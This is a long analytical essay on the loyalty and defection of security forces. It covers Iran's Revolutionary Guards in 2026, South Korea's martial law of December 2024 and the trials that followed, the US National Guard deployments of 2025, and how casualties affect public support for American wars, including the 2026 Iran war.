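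Social distance from the population can help keep security forces loyal. Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013) compares Egypt, where the army abandoned the president, with Bahrain, where the security forces stayed loyal to the monarchy. Bahrain's Sunni rulers had largely kept the Shia majority out of those forces and recruited Sunnis from abroad. Iran's Guards are mostly Iranians facing other Iranians, so the regime has to rely more on selecting them for their beliefs. A former Guard, interviewed under a false name in Ynetnews' *Inside Iran's Revolutionary Guards through the eyes of a defector*, began in the Basij, whose members report lecturers who criticise the regime and doctors who treat its opponents. Recruits who have done this for years before joining the Guards have already shown that they will act against people in their own communities.

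Nepstad also stresses material benefits and whether soldiers think the regime will last. Material benefits explain the behavior of the elite units better than that of the ordinary ones. The former Guard earned $100 to $150 a month, less than a government clerk, though he considered the job a step up in pay and status from the Basij. The special units reportedly receive substantial salaries.

Expected punishment probably mattered more than pay. In *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004), Eva Bellin argues that officers in a professional army with its own rules and careers can imagine the army surviving the ruler's fall, while those in a force built on personal ties to him expect to fall with him. The Shah's generals could hope that neutrality would protect them, but revolutionary courts began executing some of them within days. The Guards grew out of that revolution,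 and their officers have good reason to fear similar punishment after another one.

Pahlavi tried to lower that fear. Habibpour and Grewal (2026) recount in *Iran's Massacres Will Haunt the Regime* that he promised police and Guards who had not taken part in repression that they could continue to serve. The promise was sensible, but it only helped men who had not yet shot anyone. After 8 January, many of the men whose defection would have mattered most no longer qualified, and the massacre had given them a stronger reason to defend the regime.

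Terence Lee offers a different explanation in *Defect or Defend* (2015), which compares protests in four Asian countries. He finds that armies tend to defend regimes that share power through institutions, and that one-man rule creates resentment among officers, who may then defect. The Shah's rule was highly personal. The Islamic Republic also had a powerful supreme leader, but it gave the Guards and the clergy a stake in the system that could outlast him.

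Explanations like these are easier to fit to two cases after the fact than to use for prediction. A military analyst in Tehran told Ynetnews that the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, could rapidly weaken the forces' cohesion. Khamenei died in the American and Israeli airstrikes that began on 28 February, but the regime's forces did not fall apart. In April a riot policeman wrote to the journalist Roxana Saberi that he and his fellow officers were "all broken", angry and afraid to stay at their posts. They were still on duty, however, after spreading out into hospitals and shopping malls, according to Saberi's *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026).

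### The price of a second army

Khomeini's government founded the Guards in 1979 because it did not trust the army it had inherited. This is a standard method of coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces so that none of them can overthrow the ruler. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave key posts to relatives or members of their own sect, built a parallel army to balance the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the troops and each other.

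The Shah had protected himself against coups in another way, by dealing with his service chiefs separately and discouraging them from planning together. This made a plot difficult while he was in charge, but it also made it difficult for the generals to agree on how to defend his throne when he left the country.

Building a separate force of loyalists avoids that weakness, but a force strong enough to save a ruler can also remove him. Milan Svolik, in *Contracting on Violence* (2013), argues that a dictator who depends on soldiers for repression has to give them resources and independence, which they can then use to demand a say in government. Erica De Bruin, in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), finds that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, as officers move to protect their position.

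Coup-proofing also affects how much a ruler knows and whom he kills. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens compares secret police in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. She finds that the agencies gathered worse information and used more indiscriminate violence where rulers had split them up to prevent coups and recruited from a narrow group. Iran's security services had enough information to warn parents by text message and hunt for individual protesters, but they also fired heavy machine guns into streets full of families.

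Iran's leaders have a reliable force in the Guards, but they depend on it. The fourth stage of their protocol puts the Guards in charge of saving the government. HRANA had recorded more than 42,000 arrests by 28 January, and the authorities still needed men to watch hospitals, run checkpoints and guard prisoners long after the shooting stopped. A ruler who relies on the Guards for all this can hardly dismiss them, whatever they ask for in return.

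### What the campaign data show

The best-known statistics on uprisings come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The book classes each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counts it as a success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak and discernibly affected the outcome. By that test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

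Their main explanation is participation. More people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include the relatives and friends of soldiers. They report that nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. That figure is best read as an odds ratio from a statistical model, but the association is still very strong.

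Success has since become much rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s and less than 34% of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. The newer nonviolent movements were smaller on average, relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, and faced governments that had learned from earlier revolutions. Iran in 2026 fits parts of this description, but not the smaller size. Chenoweth had observed that no campaign in the data failed after 3.5% of the population took part, but later found exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain. In Iran, 3.5% is a little over 3 million people. The UN mission writes of "millions" in the streets on 8 January, but nobody has a reliable count.

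Critics object to how the data classify campaigns. Iran's 1979 revolution is counted as a nonviolent success, even though armed men spent its last two days storming bases and police stations. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), show that many movements in the nonviolent category included rioting, and that such unarmed violence often accompanied moves towards democracy. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), separates campaigns with unarmed violence from peaceful ones and finds that the advantage of strict nonviolence largely disappears. The data also leave out movements that a government crushes before they grow large, so the success rate overstates the odds for people deciding whether to start a movement.

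The figure for defections has a weakness that recoding can't fix, which is that defection helps a campaign win, but soldiers also defect because they can see it is winning. When the Shah's generals declared themselves neutral, he had been abroad for almost four weeks and the crowds already had the army's rifles.

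## Seoul in 2024 and American cities in 2025: troops, parliament and courts

In Beijing in 1989, the legislature that might have rejected martial law never met. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members votes to end it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, he could keep it in place only if fewer than 151 of the Assembly's 300 members voted against it. He had soldiers and police at the building, but 190 members voted to end martial law within about two and a half hours.

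In 2025, President Donald Trump sent soldiers to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago over the objections of the states' governors. The soldiers obeyed him, and the states sued.

### The night of 3 December

Yoon, a conservative, had been fighting an Assembly controlled by the liberal opposition, which had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials and was cutting his budget. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) reports that he went on television at 10:23 p.m. and said he was defending the country from "North Korean communist forces". About 1,900 police officers blocked the way into the Assembly, according to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog.

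In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), the law professor Yoomin Won explains that the special forces came late because their helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused the first request at 10:46, and two more after it, because the callers would not clearly explain the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, and they reached the Assembly at around 11:40. Kim could refuse by insisting on an answer to a routine question, without having to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

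At about 11:25 the army chief of staff, Park An-su, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to parliament, asked citizens to come and protect it, and climbed a fence to get in. The Assembly's 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed in too. By around midnight, more than 150 members had arrived, though many struggled to reach the chamber.

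Soldiers then smashed windows to enter the main building. Staff piled boxes, tables and chairs behind the doors, and some sprayed fire extinguishers at the troops, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. Members shouted at Woo to hurry, but he told them to be patient because he wanted a vote that nobody could later call invalid.

Yoon phoned Kwak Jong-keun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out before enough of them had gathered. Kwak testified that he had asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and that they had told him no (The Asia Business Daily, *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). Kim Hyun-tae, who led the 707th Special Missions Group inside the compound, said he had warned Kwak that pushing further would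 be dangerous. Both men had reason to stress their reluctance. A court later sentenced Kim to 12 years in prison for his part in sealing off the Assembly. He was accused of having his men break the windows and shut off the power, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026).

Just after 1 a.m., the members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Troops began to leave within minutes. Yoon did not formally lift the decree until about 4:30, and prosecutors say that in the meantime he told one commander he could declare martial law again.

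### What the courts found

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from using its powers, and it rejected his claim that martial law was only a warning to the opposition. The judges attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but said this did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, unofficial translation).

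On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges found that sending troops to paralyse the Assembly made his actions an insurrection. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, because that might deter presidents from using the army in a real emergency, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. Yoon complained that the opposition had made governing impossible. The judges replied that "one cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible", as translated in The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026).

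The court decided against the death penalty partly because of efforts to limit the use of live ammunition and direct physical force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Some of this restraint came from senior commanders. Park had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blanks, and Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, had told his men to go unarmed. In September 2026 the same court still sentenced Park to 10 years, Lee to 15 and Kwak to nine. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026) reports that the judges attributed the lack of violence by Lee's troops to the passivity of officers and soldiers at the scene and to the resistance of citizens.

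Nobody knows what those soldiers would have done if their officers had ordered them to shoot. CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* reports that prosecutors allege Yoon told Lee his troops could fire if they had to. No such order seems to have reached the soldiers at the doors.

Yoon has appealed, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the Supreme Court called the decree unconstitutional and illegal in the case of the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, as News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports. But the court sent Han's case back to the appeals court because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon subvert the constitution.

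### Why a vote can change what soldiers do

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people involved in seven attempts in Ghana. He argues in *Seizing Power* that a coup resembles a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing, more than a battle or an election. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, plotters win by convincing the armed forces that almost everyone already supports them. This is why they often seize the radio station first.

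A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer thinks a takeover will succeed with probability *p*. If he refuses to help and it succeeds, he suffers a punishment *R*. If he helps and it fails, he suffers a punishment *F*. Refusing has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and helping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, so he does better by helping if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *R*).

If the punishment for helping a failed takeover is as bad as the punishment for refusing to help a successful one, an officer helps whenever he thinks the takeover has a better than even chance. If the punishment for helping a failed takeover is twice as bad, he helps only if he thinks its chances are better than two in three. But the chances depend on what other officers do, and they are making the same calculation. The same group of officers, with the same private opinion of the president, could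 therefore nearly all obey or nearly all refuse.

A public vote changes this calculation for everyone at once. An officer who privately learns that martial law is illegal still doesn't know whether his colleagues will act on it. After a televised vote of 190 to 0, he knows they have heard the same news, and that they know he has heard it. Hume's "presumed opinion of others" then works against the president. Yoon also didn't cut off communications. His decree put the media under military control, but the army took no immediate steps to enforce this. Iran's rulers cut off mobile phones before the shooting spread in January 2026.

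The best evidence that the vote changed minds comes from the case against Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command. He became famous for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge to the Assembly, and the defence ministry gave him a medal in 2025. In August 2026, a second team of special prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. They say that when a major at the bridge asked at 1:04 a.m. what his mission was, Cho told him to drag everyone out of the Assembly. About 20 minutes later, Cho told him to wait nearby because the situation was strange, according to 경향신문's *서강대교 넘지 말라"했던 '무죄' 조성현···종합특검선 "불법계엄 알고도 국회에 병력" 기소*. The members had voted just before the first order, so news of the vote could have reached Cho between the two.

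According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, Cho's lawyers say he thought he was in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and deliberately kept his men at the bridge. The first special counsel had accepted that Cho was passive and that he then refused. Even if the newer prosecutors are right, the vote may have changed his orders simply because the troops had gone to prevent it, and there was much less point in dragging anyone out afterward.

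The vote also can't explain the delays that came before it. Kim Moon-sang had held up the helicopters, and all seven members of the Defense Counterintelligence Command's legal office, including its director, had opposed seizing servers from the National Election Commission, where Yoon had sent troops to look for evidence of fraud. These delays gave legislators time to vote, and the vote gave hesitant officers a reason to stop.

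### The memory of Gwangju

Many at the Assembly remembered an earlier martial law or had grown up hearing about it. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan, who had seized control of the army the previous December, extended martial law to the whole country and closed the Assembly. In the southern city of Gwangju, paratroopers beat students and bystanders and then fired on a crowd. Residents armed themselves and drove the soldiers out, but the army retook the city on 27 May. Official counts put the dead and missing at roughly 200 or more, and many residents believe the true figure is much higher.

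Chun became president and stayed in office until 1988. In 1996 a court sentenced him to death for insurrection and other crimes, but an appeals court reduced the sentence to life in prison. His successor, Roh Tae-woo, and several other former generals also went to prison. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that soldiers who stop parliament from working for a considerable time have subverted the constitution, even if they have not abolished parliament. The judges who convicted Yoon applied the same test, in the courtroom where Chun had been sentenced.

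These prosecutions raised *F* in the calculation above, the penalty for joining a takeover that fails. Kwak told the Assembly's defence committee that he had worried about what would happen later to soldiers who carried out Yoon's order. His troops belonged to the same command as the paratroopers in Gwangju. But the deterrent was weaker than the sentences suggest, because a presidential pardon freed Chun and Roh in December 1997, after about two years. Past trials didn't stop Yoon, a former prosecutor, or the generals who planned the operation with him.

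The new trials could make officers more cautious, but charging Cho may discourage witnesses. An official from the first special counsel's team objected that prosecuting soldiers for failing to refuse an unlawful order judges them with hindsight, as 하 (2026) reports in *서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현도 기소… 종합특검 ‘성과 내기’ 논란*. Officers who cooperated with investigators could now withdraw their statements to protect themselves. An officer already taking part also has less reason to turn back if prosecutors will charge him anyway.

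*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) suggests another reason a failed attempt can matter for years. When a regime survives a coup attempt, everyone learns that it is fairly strong, so officers expect one another to stay out of the next one even if they are unhappy.

### Soldiers in Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

The US National Guard consists mostly of part-time soldiers who normally answer to the governors of their states. The president can take command of them, or "federalise" them, in certain circumstances. On 7 June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump federalised the California Guard over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. He eventually sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 Marines.

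Three laws governed how Trump could use troops. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act covers federalised Guard troops but not those under a governor's command. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that lets the president use soldiers against rebellions or when obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Presidents used it to enforce desegregation in the 1950s and 1960s, and George H. W. Bush used it during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, at the governor's request. Trump relied instead on a less familiar law that lets a president federalise the Guard during an invasion, during a rebellion or the danger of one, or when he cannot execute the laws with "the regular forces".

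In *Newsom v. Trump*, Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 12 June that Trump had acted illegally. An appeals court suspended the order the same day. A week later its three judges unanimously let the deployment continue, reasoning that courts must defer heavily to the president's reading of the facts.

After a trial, Breyer ruled in September that the government had also broken the Posse Comitatus Act. Soldiers had set up perimeters and traffic blockades after instructors told them that a "constitutional exception" allowed some of the tasks on their list of forbidden ones. The Army general in command, Scott Sherman, testified that when he objected to plans for an operation in MacArthur Park, a Border Patrol chief questioned his loyalty to the country. The appeals court put this ruling on hold as well.

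In late September Trump called Portland "war ravaged" and federalised 200 Oregon Guard troops. Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed in his first term, blocked the deployment on 4 October and wrote that his assessment was "simply untethered to the facts". Within a day, the government was sending California Guard troops instead. Immergut then barred it from deploying any state's federalised Guard troops in Oregon.

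In Chicago, Trump federalised about 300 Illinois Guard troops and brought in about 200 from Texas. Judge April Perry blocked their deployment on 9 October, and an appeals court let Trump keep control of the troops but not deploy them. The government then asked the Supreme Court to allow the deployment.

On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Illinois. The law allowed him to call up the Guard if he was unable to execute the laws with "the regular forces". The government took that phrase to include civilian officers such as immigration agents, so Trump could call up the Guard if those officers were struggling. The majority thought it probably meant the regular armed forces. On that reading, the president must be unable to execute the laws even with the Army and Marines, and the provision applies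 only where he could lawfully use them for that purpose. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids this, and the government had not identified an exception for Illinois. It had claimed an inherent power to protect federal buildings and staff, but it had also argued that protecting them did not count as executing the laws.

The order was interim and left the Insurrection Act untouched. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, noted that the majority's reading could lead a president to use regular soldiers more and the Guard less.

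On 31 December, Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities, but said federal forces would return, perhaps "in a much different and stronger form". Guard troops stayed in Washington, where the president commands the local Guard, and in Memphis and New Orleans, where the governors supported the deployments. In January 2026, the government had about 3,000 immigration officers and other federal agents in and around Minneapolis. After an agent shot and killed a woman there and protests grew, Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act. The Pentagon put about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but Trump did not send them.

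### How narrow the duty to disobey is

American service members must obey lawful orders. Under the US military's *Manual for Courts-Martial*, courts infer that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who follows an illegal order has a defence unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. An American military appeals court applied a similar test in 1973 to Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had been following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. An Israeli court had expressed the same idea in the 1950s, after border police shot villagers returning home from work, when it said that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

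These rules clearly cover an order to shoot prisoners, but they don't help a Guard soldier ordered to stand in a line outside a federal building in Los Angeles. Whether that order was lawful depended on what "the regular forces" meant in an old statute. Three appeals judges sided with the president in June, but six justices read the statute differently in December. A soldier who refused in June would have risked a court-martial, where a judge would decide whether the order was lawful, while one who obeyed would almost certainly have faced no charge.

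In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of sedition "punishable by DEATH". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, and tried to reduce his rank and pension as a retired Navy captain. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026.

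South Korea's Supreme Court also ruled in 1988 that nobody has to obey a clearly illegal order, in a case about police officers who had tortured a student to death. But few of the officers who slowed down martial law in 2024 openly relied on that principle. Most asked for clarification, cited a procedure or did the job slowly. Shirking like this protects an officer whichever side wins, and he can do it without being certain that the order is illegal.

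### Whether law restrained the president

Courts kept federalised Guard troops off the streets of Portland and Chicago for most of the time Trump wanted them there. A judge he had appointed ruled against him, and so did six justices of a largely conservative Supreme Court. He then withdrew the troops, even though he could have tried to invoke the Insurrection Act. On this account, the law worked as it should, because the government complied after losing in court.

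The opposing view is that it worked only because the government chose to comply, since courts have no troops. In Los Angeles, the appeals court let soldiers stay for months after the first judge ruled the deployment illegal. The Posse Comitatus Act is a criminal law, but there is no known conviction under it, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and a president can pardon everyone else involved. In the calculation used for the Korean case, *F* would be close to zero for an American officer who follows an illegal deployment order.

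The second view fits the evidence better, although compliance was not a free choice. A president who openly defies the Supreme Court has to find officers and officials who will defy it with him, and he can't be sure how many would. That uncertainty may have restrained Trump, but he never tested it by ordering troops to remain in a city in defiance of a final ruling. He also had less need to defy the Court, because its order took away only one legal route for one kind of force, and he could send far more civilian agents to Minneapolis than the number of Guard troops he had assembled for Chicago.

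In South Korea, a president defied a court. On 3 January 2025, after the Assembly had impeached Yoon and suspended his powers, investigators came to his residence with an arrest warrant. His bodyguards and some soldiers formed a human wall, and the investigators left after several hours. On 15 January they returned with thousands of police. Most of the bodyguards stood aside, and Yoon gave himself up. The warrant was equally valid both times, but many more officers were ready to enforce it the second time, and Yoon no longer commanded them. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which the president oversees.

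## American wars from Vietnam to Iran: how soldiers' deaths affect public support

A democracy that fights abroad depends on the support of its voters, who may turn against a war as their own soldiers die. Casualty tolerance is the number of its own soldiers' deaths that a public accepts before it stops supporting a war. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, and many politicians and generals afterwards believed that the public would tolerate very few deaths in future wars. If they were right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a serious constraint on governments.

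### Mueller's curve

In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Pollsters had repeatedly asked Americans whether entering each war had been a mistake. Support started high in both wars and fell as casualties mounted. Although the protests against Vietnam were much louder, support for the two wars followed nearly the same curve. Each time total American casualties grew tenfold, support dropped by about 15 percentage points. As an equation,

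*S* = *a* − 15 × log₁₀(*C*),

where *S* is the percentage who support the war, *C* is the number of casualties so far, and *a* is a constant that sets the starting level for each war.

Suppose 65% of the public supports a war when casualties reach 1,000. Under the equation, support falls to 50% at 10,000 casualties and 35% at 100,000. Each doubling of casualties lowers support by about 4.5 points. Another 100 casualties lower it by about 0.6 points when the total is 1,000, but by less than 0.1 points when it is 10,000.

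In a later article on Iraq, which Econlib quotes, Mueller explained why support for a war falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Reluctant supporters drop away early, and the more committed supporters who remain are much slower to change their minds.

The curve describes how support falls better than it predicts how many deaths a public will accept. By early 2005, after about 1,500 American combat deaths in Iraq, over half of Americans called that war a mistake. Mueller noted that opinion on Vietnam reached the same point only around the Tet offensive of 1968, after nearly 20,000 deaths, more than ten times as many. The equation accounts for this difference through *a*, which researchers can estimate only from polls on the war in question.

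A good fit to Mueller's curve also doesn't show that deaths cause support to fall. Total casualties can only rise, and a war's length and cost rise with them, so almost any war that slowly loses support will fit a similar curve. The equation also rules out a recovery in support, but there was one during the Korean War. Polls cited by History News Network show support falling from 66% in August 1950 to 39% in December, after China entered the war and drove American forces back. When American forces halted the Chinese offensive and launched their own, support rose again, even as American deaths passed 20,000.

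### Expected success, recent losses and party leaders

In *Success Matters* (2006), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people will accept deaths in a war they expect to win, a theory that fits the Korean recovery. They reanalysed public polls on Iraq and ran a series of their own. They found that people's willingness to tolerate deaths depended on whether they thought the war was right and, more strongly, on whether they thought it would succeed.

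They also divided the Iraq war into the invasion, the occupation, and the period after the United States formally handed over sovereignty in June 2004. Mounting deaths were associated with falling approval of President George W. Bush only during the occupation. In *Correspondence*, in the same journal, Louis Klarevas objected that this division was artificial. This matters because a researcher who can choose where the phases begin has more chances to find a pattern.

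People who already oppose a war also have a reason to say it will fail, so it is hard to tell whether expecting defeat lowers support. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) used rare surveys from the Korean and Vietnam wars that asked about the chances of victory, and found that these expectations affected support. But such surveys cannot fully separate expecting defeat from disliking the war.

People may also react more to recent deaths than to the cumulative total. *War, casualties, and public opinion* (Gartner and Segura, 1998) reanalysed Mueller's data and found that recent casualties helped to explain opinion when losses were accelerating. Their earlier paper with Michael Wilkening, *All Politics Are Local* (1997), found that during Vietnam, people from areas with heavier recent losses were more likely to disapprove of the war. If that holds generally, a government can limit the effect of casualties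 on public support by recruiting from a few regions, so that most of the losses fall there.

Adam Berinsky doubts that most people weigh a war's costs and benefits at all. In *Assuming the costs of war* (2007), which uses surveys from the Second World War and Iraq, he finds that the public gives political leaders great latitude to fight a war they agree about, but divides when they disagree. In an experiment during the Iraq war, he told some respondents how many Americans had died, and the information barely changed their support.

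### Vietnam after 1968

Even when a public turns against a war, the government may not end it. In August 1965, 24% of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake. That share rose to 53% by August 1968 and 61% by May 1971. But American forces fought on until January 1973, and more than 20,000 of them died after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969.

Nixon responded to public opinion by reducing the number of Americans at risk. He withdrew ground troops, handed more of the fighting to the South Vietnamese army and relied heavily on bombing, which he extended to Cambodia. The war remained unpopular, but fewer families had a son in it, and American deaths fell from almost 17,000 in 1968 to about 2,400 in 1971.

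The war in Afghanistan went on even longer after the public had turned against it. In 2012, 67% of Americans said it had not been worth fighting, but the troops stayed for another nine years, until the Taliban retook the country.

### Mogadishu, 1993

Somalia is the usual example of very low public tolerance for soldiers' deaths. On 3 and 4 October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in the capital, Mogadishu, in a raid on lieutenants of the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid. Television showed a crowd dragging an American's body through the streets. On 7 October President Bill Clinton announced that American forces would leave by the end of March. Many politicians and officers concluded that 18 deaths had been enough to make the public demand a withdrawal.

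The polls do not support this. About three-quarters of Americans approved of the mission in December 1992, when its purpose was to protect food deliveries. Support had already dropped to around half or less by September 1993, after the mission became a hunt for Aidid. Both chambers of Congress voted that month to ask Clinton to explain his goals and seek their approval. In the days after the battle, roughly four in ten people wanted the troops out immediately, while a little over half favoured sending more. Clinton sent more troops before withdrawing the force.

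The deaths probably forced Clinton to set a date for withdrawal, but Congress and the public had already lost confidence in the mission's purpose before the deaths, as Berinsky or Gelpi and his co-authors would expect.

The mistaken lesson of Mogadishu was one reason the Clinton administration avoided intervening when genocide began in Rwanda six months later. A government that overestimates how much casualties will turn its public against a war will stay out of wars the public might have accepted, including some that could have saved many lives.

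### A war that was unpopular before the deaths

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In an early Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 27% of Americans approved. By contrast, *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025) describes short-term boosts in public support at the beginning of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

El Cronista's *23 US troops dead, 865 wounded* lists the main American losses by date. An Iranian drone killed six Army reservists in Kuwait on 1 March, and six airmen died on 12 March when their refuelling plane went down in Iraq. A ceasefire began on 7 April, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June that was meant to make it last. The deal broke down in early July after Iranian attacks on shipping. An Iranian attack in Jordan killed three more soldiers on 17 July.

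Eighteen American troops had died in the war with Iran as of 26 July, according to ABC News' *Pentagon quietly updates how it categorizes Iran war casualties* (2026). In a survey of 1,165 adults that same week, 33% said the war had been worth fighting and 64% said it had not (AP-NORC, *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting*, 2026). A survey of 2,156 adults earlier in July found a split of 31% to 68% (Smeltz and El Baz, *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting*, 2026). When Americans were asked almost the same question about Iraq in 2012, 67% said that war had not been worth it. Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by then, about 250 times as many as in the war with Iran.

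Mueller's equation does not explain this, because the constant *a* absorbs it. Dead and wounded together rose from 642 at the time of the Smeltz and El Baz survey to 888 by the end of October, according to figures in Frank's *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* (2026). For that increase, the equation predicts a fall in support of about two points, which is too small for most polls to detect, so the later course of the war does not test the slope. In early November, a polling average quoted in *Iran conflict was 'crucial' factor in Republican rout* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, put support at 35.9%. The questions differ too much to say that support rose, but it clearly did not collapse as the deaths accumulated.

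A defender of Mueller could plausibly reply that the reluctant supporters who usually abandon a war in its first months never supported this one, so even the first polls showed support close to its committed core. But that would mean something other than American deaths had kept the reluctant supporters from backing the war.

Party loyalty explains more. AP-NORC found that 61% of Republicans thought the war worthwhile, compared with 10% of Democrats. Among Republicans, Smeltz and El Baz found that 77% of those who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement thought the war worth fighting, compared with 41% of the others. Berinsky would predict this pattern for a war that one party's leader started and the other party's leaders opposed.

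Even among Republicans, approval of Trump's handling of Iran fell from 71% in June to 61% in July, while the truce was falling apart. The war had also made petrol more expensive. The share of Americans who called the cost of petrol a major source of stress rose from 27% in February, before the war began, to 40% in July. Trump had predicted a war of four to five weeks, but by the summer 80% of Americans expected it to last for an extended period. Only 31% were confident that it would stop Iran's nuclear programme. Gelpi and his co-authors would expect support to be low under those conditions. But the effect of expected success is hard to separate from that of party here too, since Democrats had good reason to doubt both the war and Trump.

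The theory of local losses is hard to apply to so few deaths, because hardly any Americans live near a family that has lost someone. People also can't react to deaths they don't know about, and the Pentagon's count leaves out civilian contractors. In late July the count briefly fell from 18 to 14, which a spokesperson blamed on temporary data problems. The Jerusalem Post's *US updates count of service members killed in Operation Epic Fury* cites a Washington Post report from September that the official figure may have left out at least four service members.

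### Congress, the midterms and the blockade

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is meant to stop a president from fighting for more than 60 days without Congress's approval. On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House-passed measure telling Trump to end the Iran war, and the White House said the measure had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) described this as the first time since 1973 that both chambers had approved such a direction to a president, though Congress had passed similar joint resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed. The 2026 measure did not go to the president for signature, so he could not veto it, but it also did not become law.

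Later attempts did worse. The House passed another resolution by 220 to 204 on 15 September. The Senate rejected one by 49 to 50 on 24 September, according to Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war*, and another by 48 to 51 on 19 November. The administration considers the 1973 act itself unconstitutional, according to *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (Frudd, 2026).

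Congress has more control over money. CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* gives an official estimate that the war had directly cost about $38 billion by 1 August and would cost another $2 billion to $3 billion a month. A Republican plan to provide up to $73 billion stalled in the Senate because its backers had attached an unrelated voting bill. On 1 December Trump said the government would be "okay" if Congress refused more funds, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* from that day.

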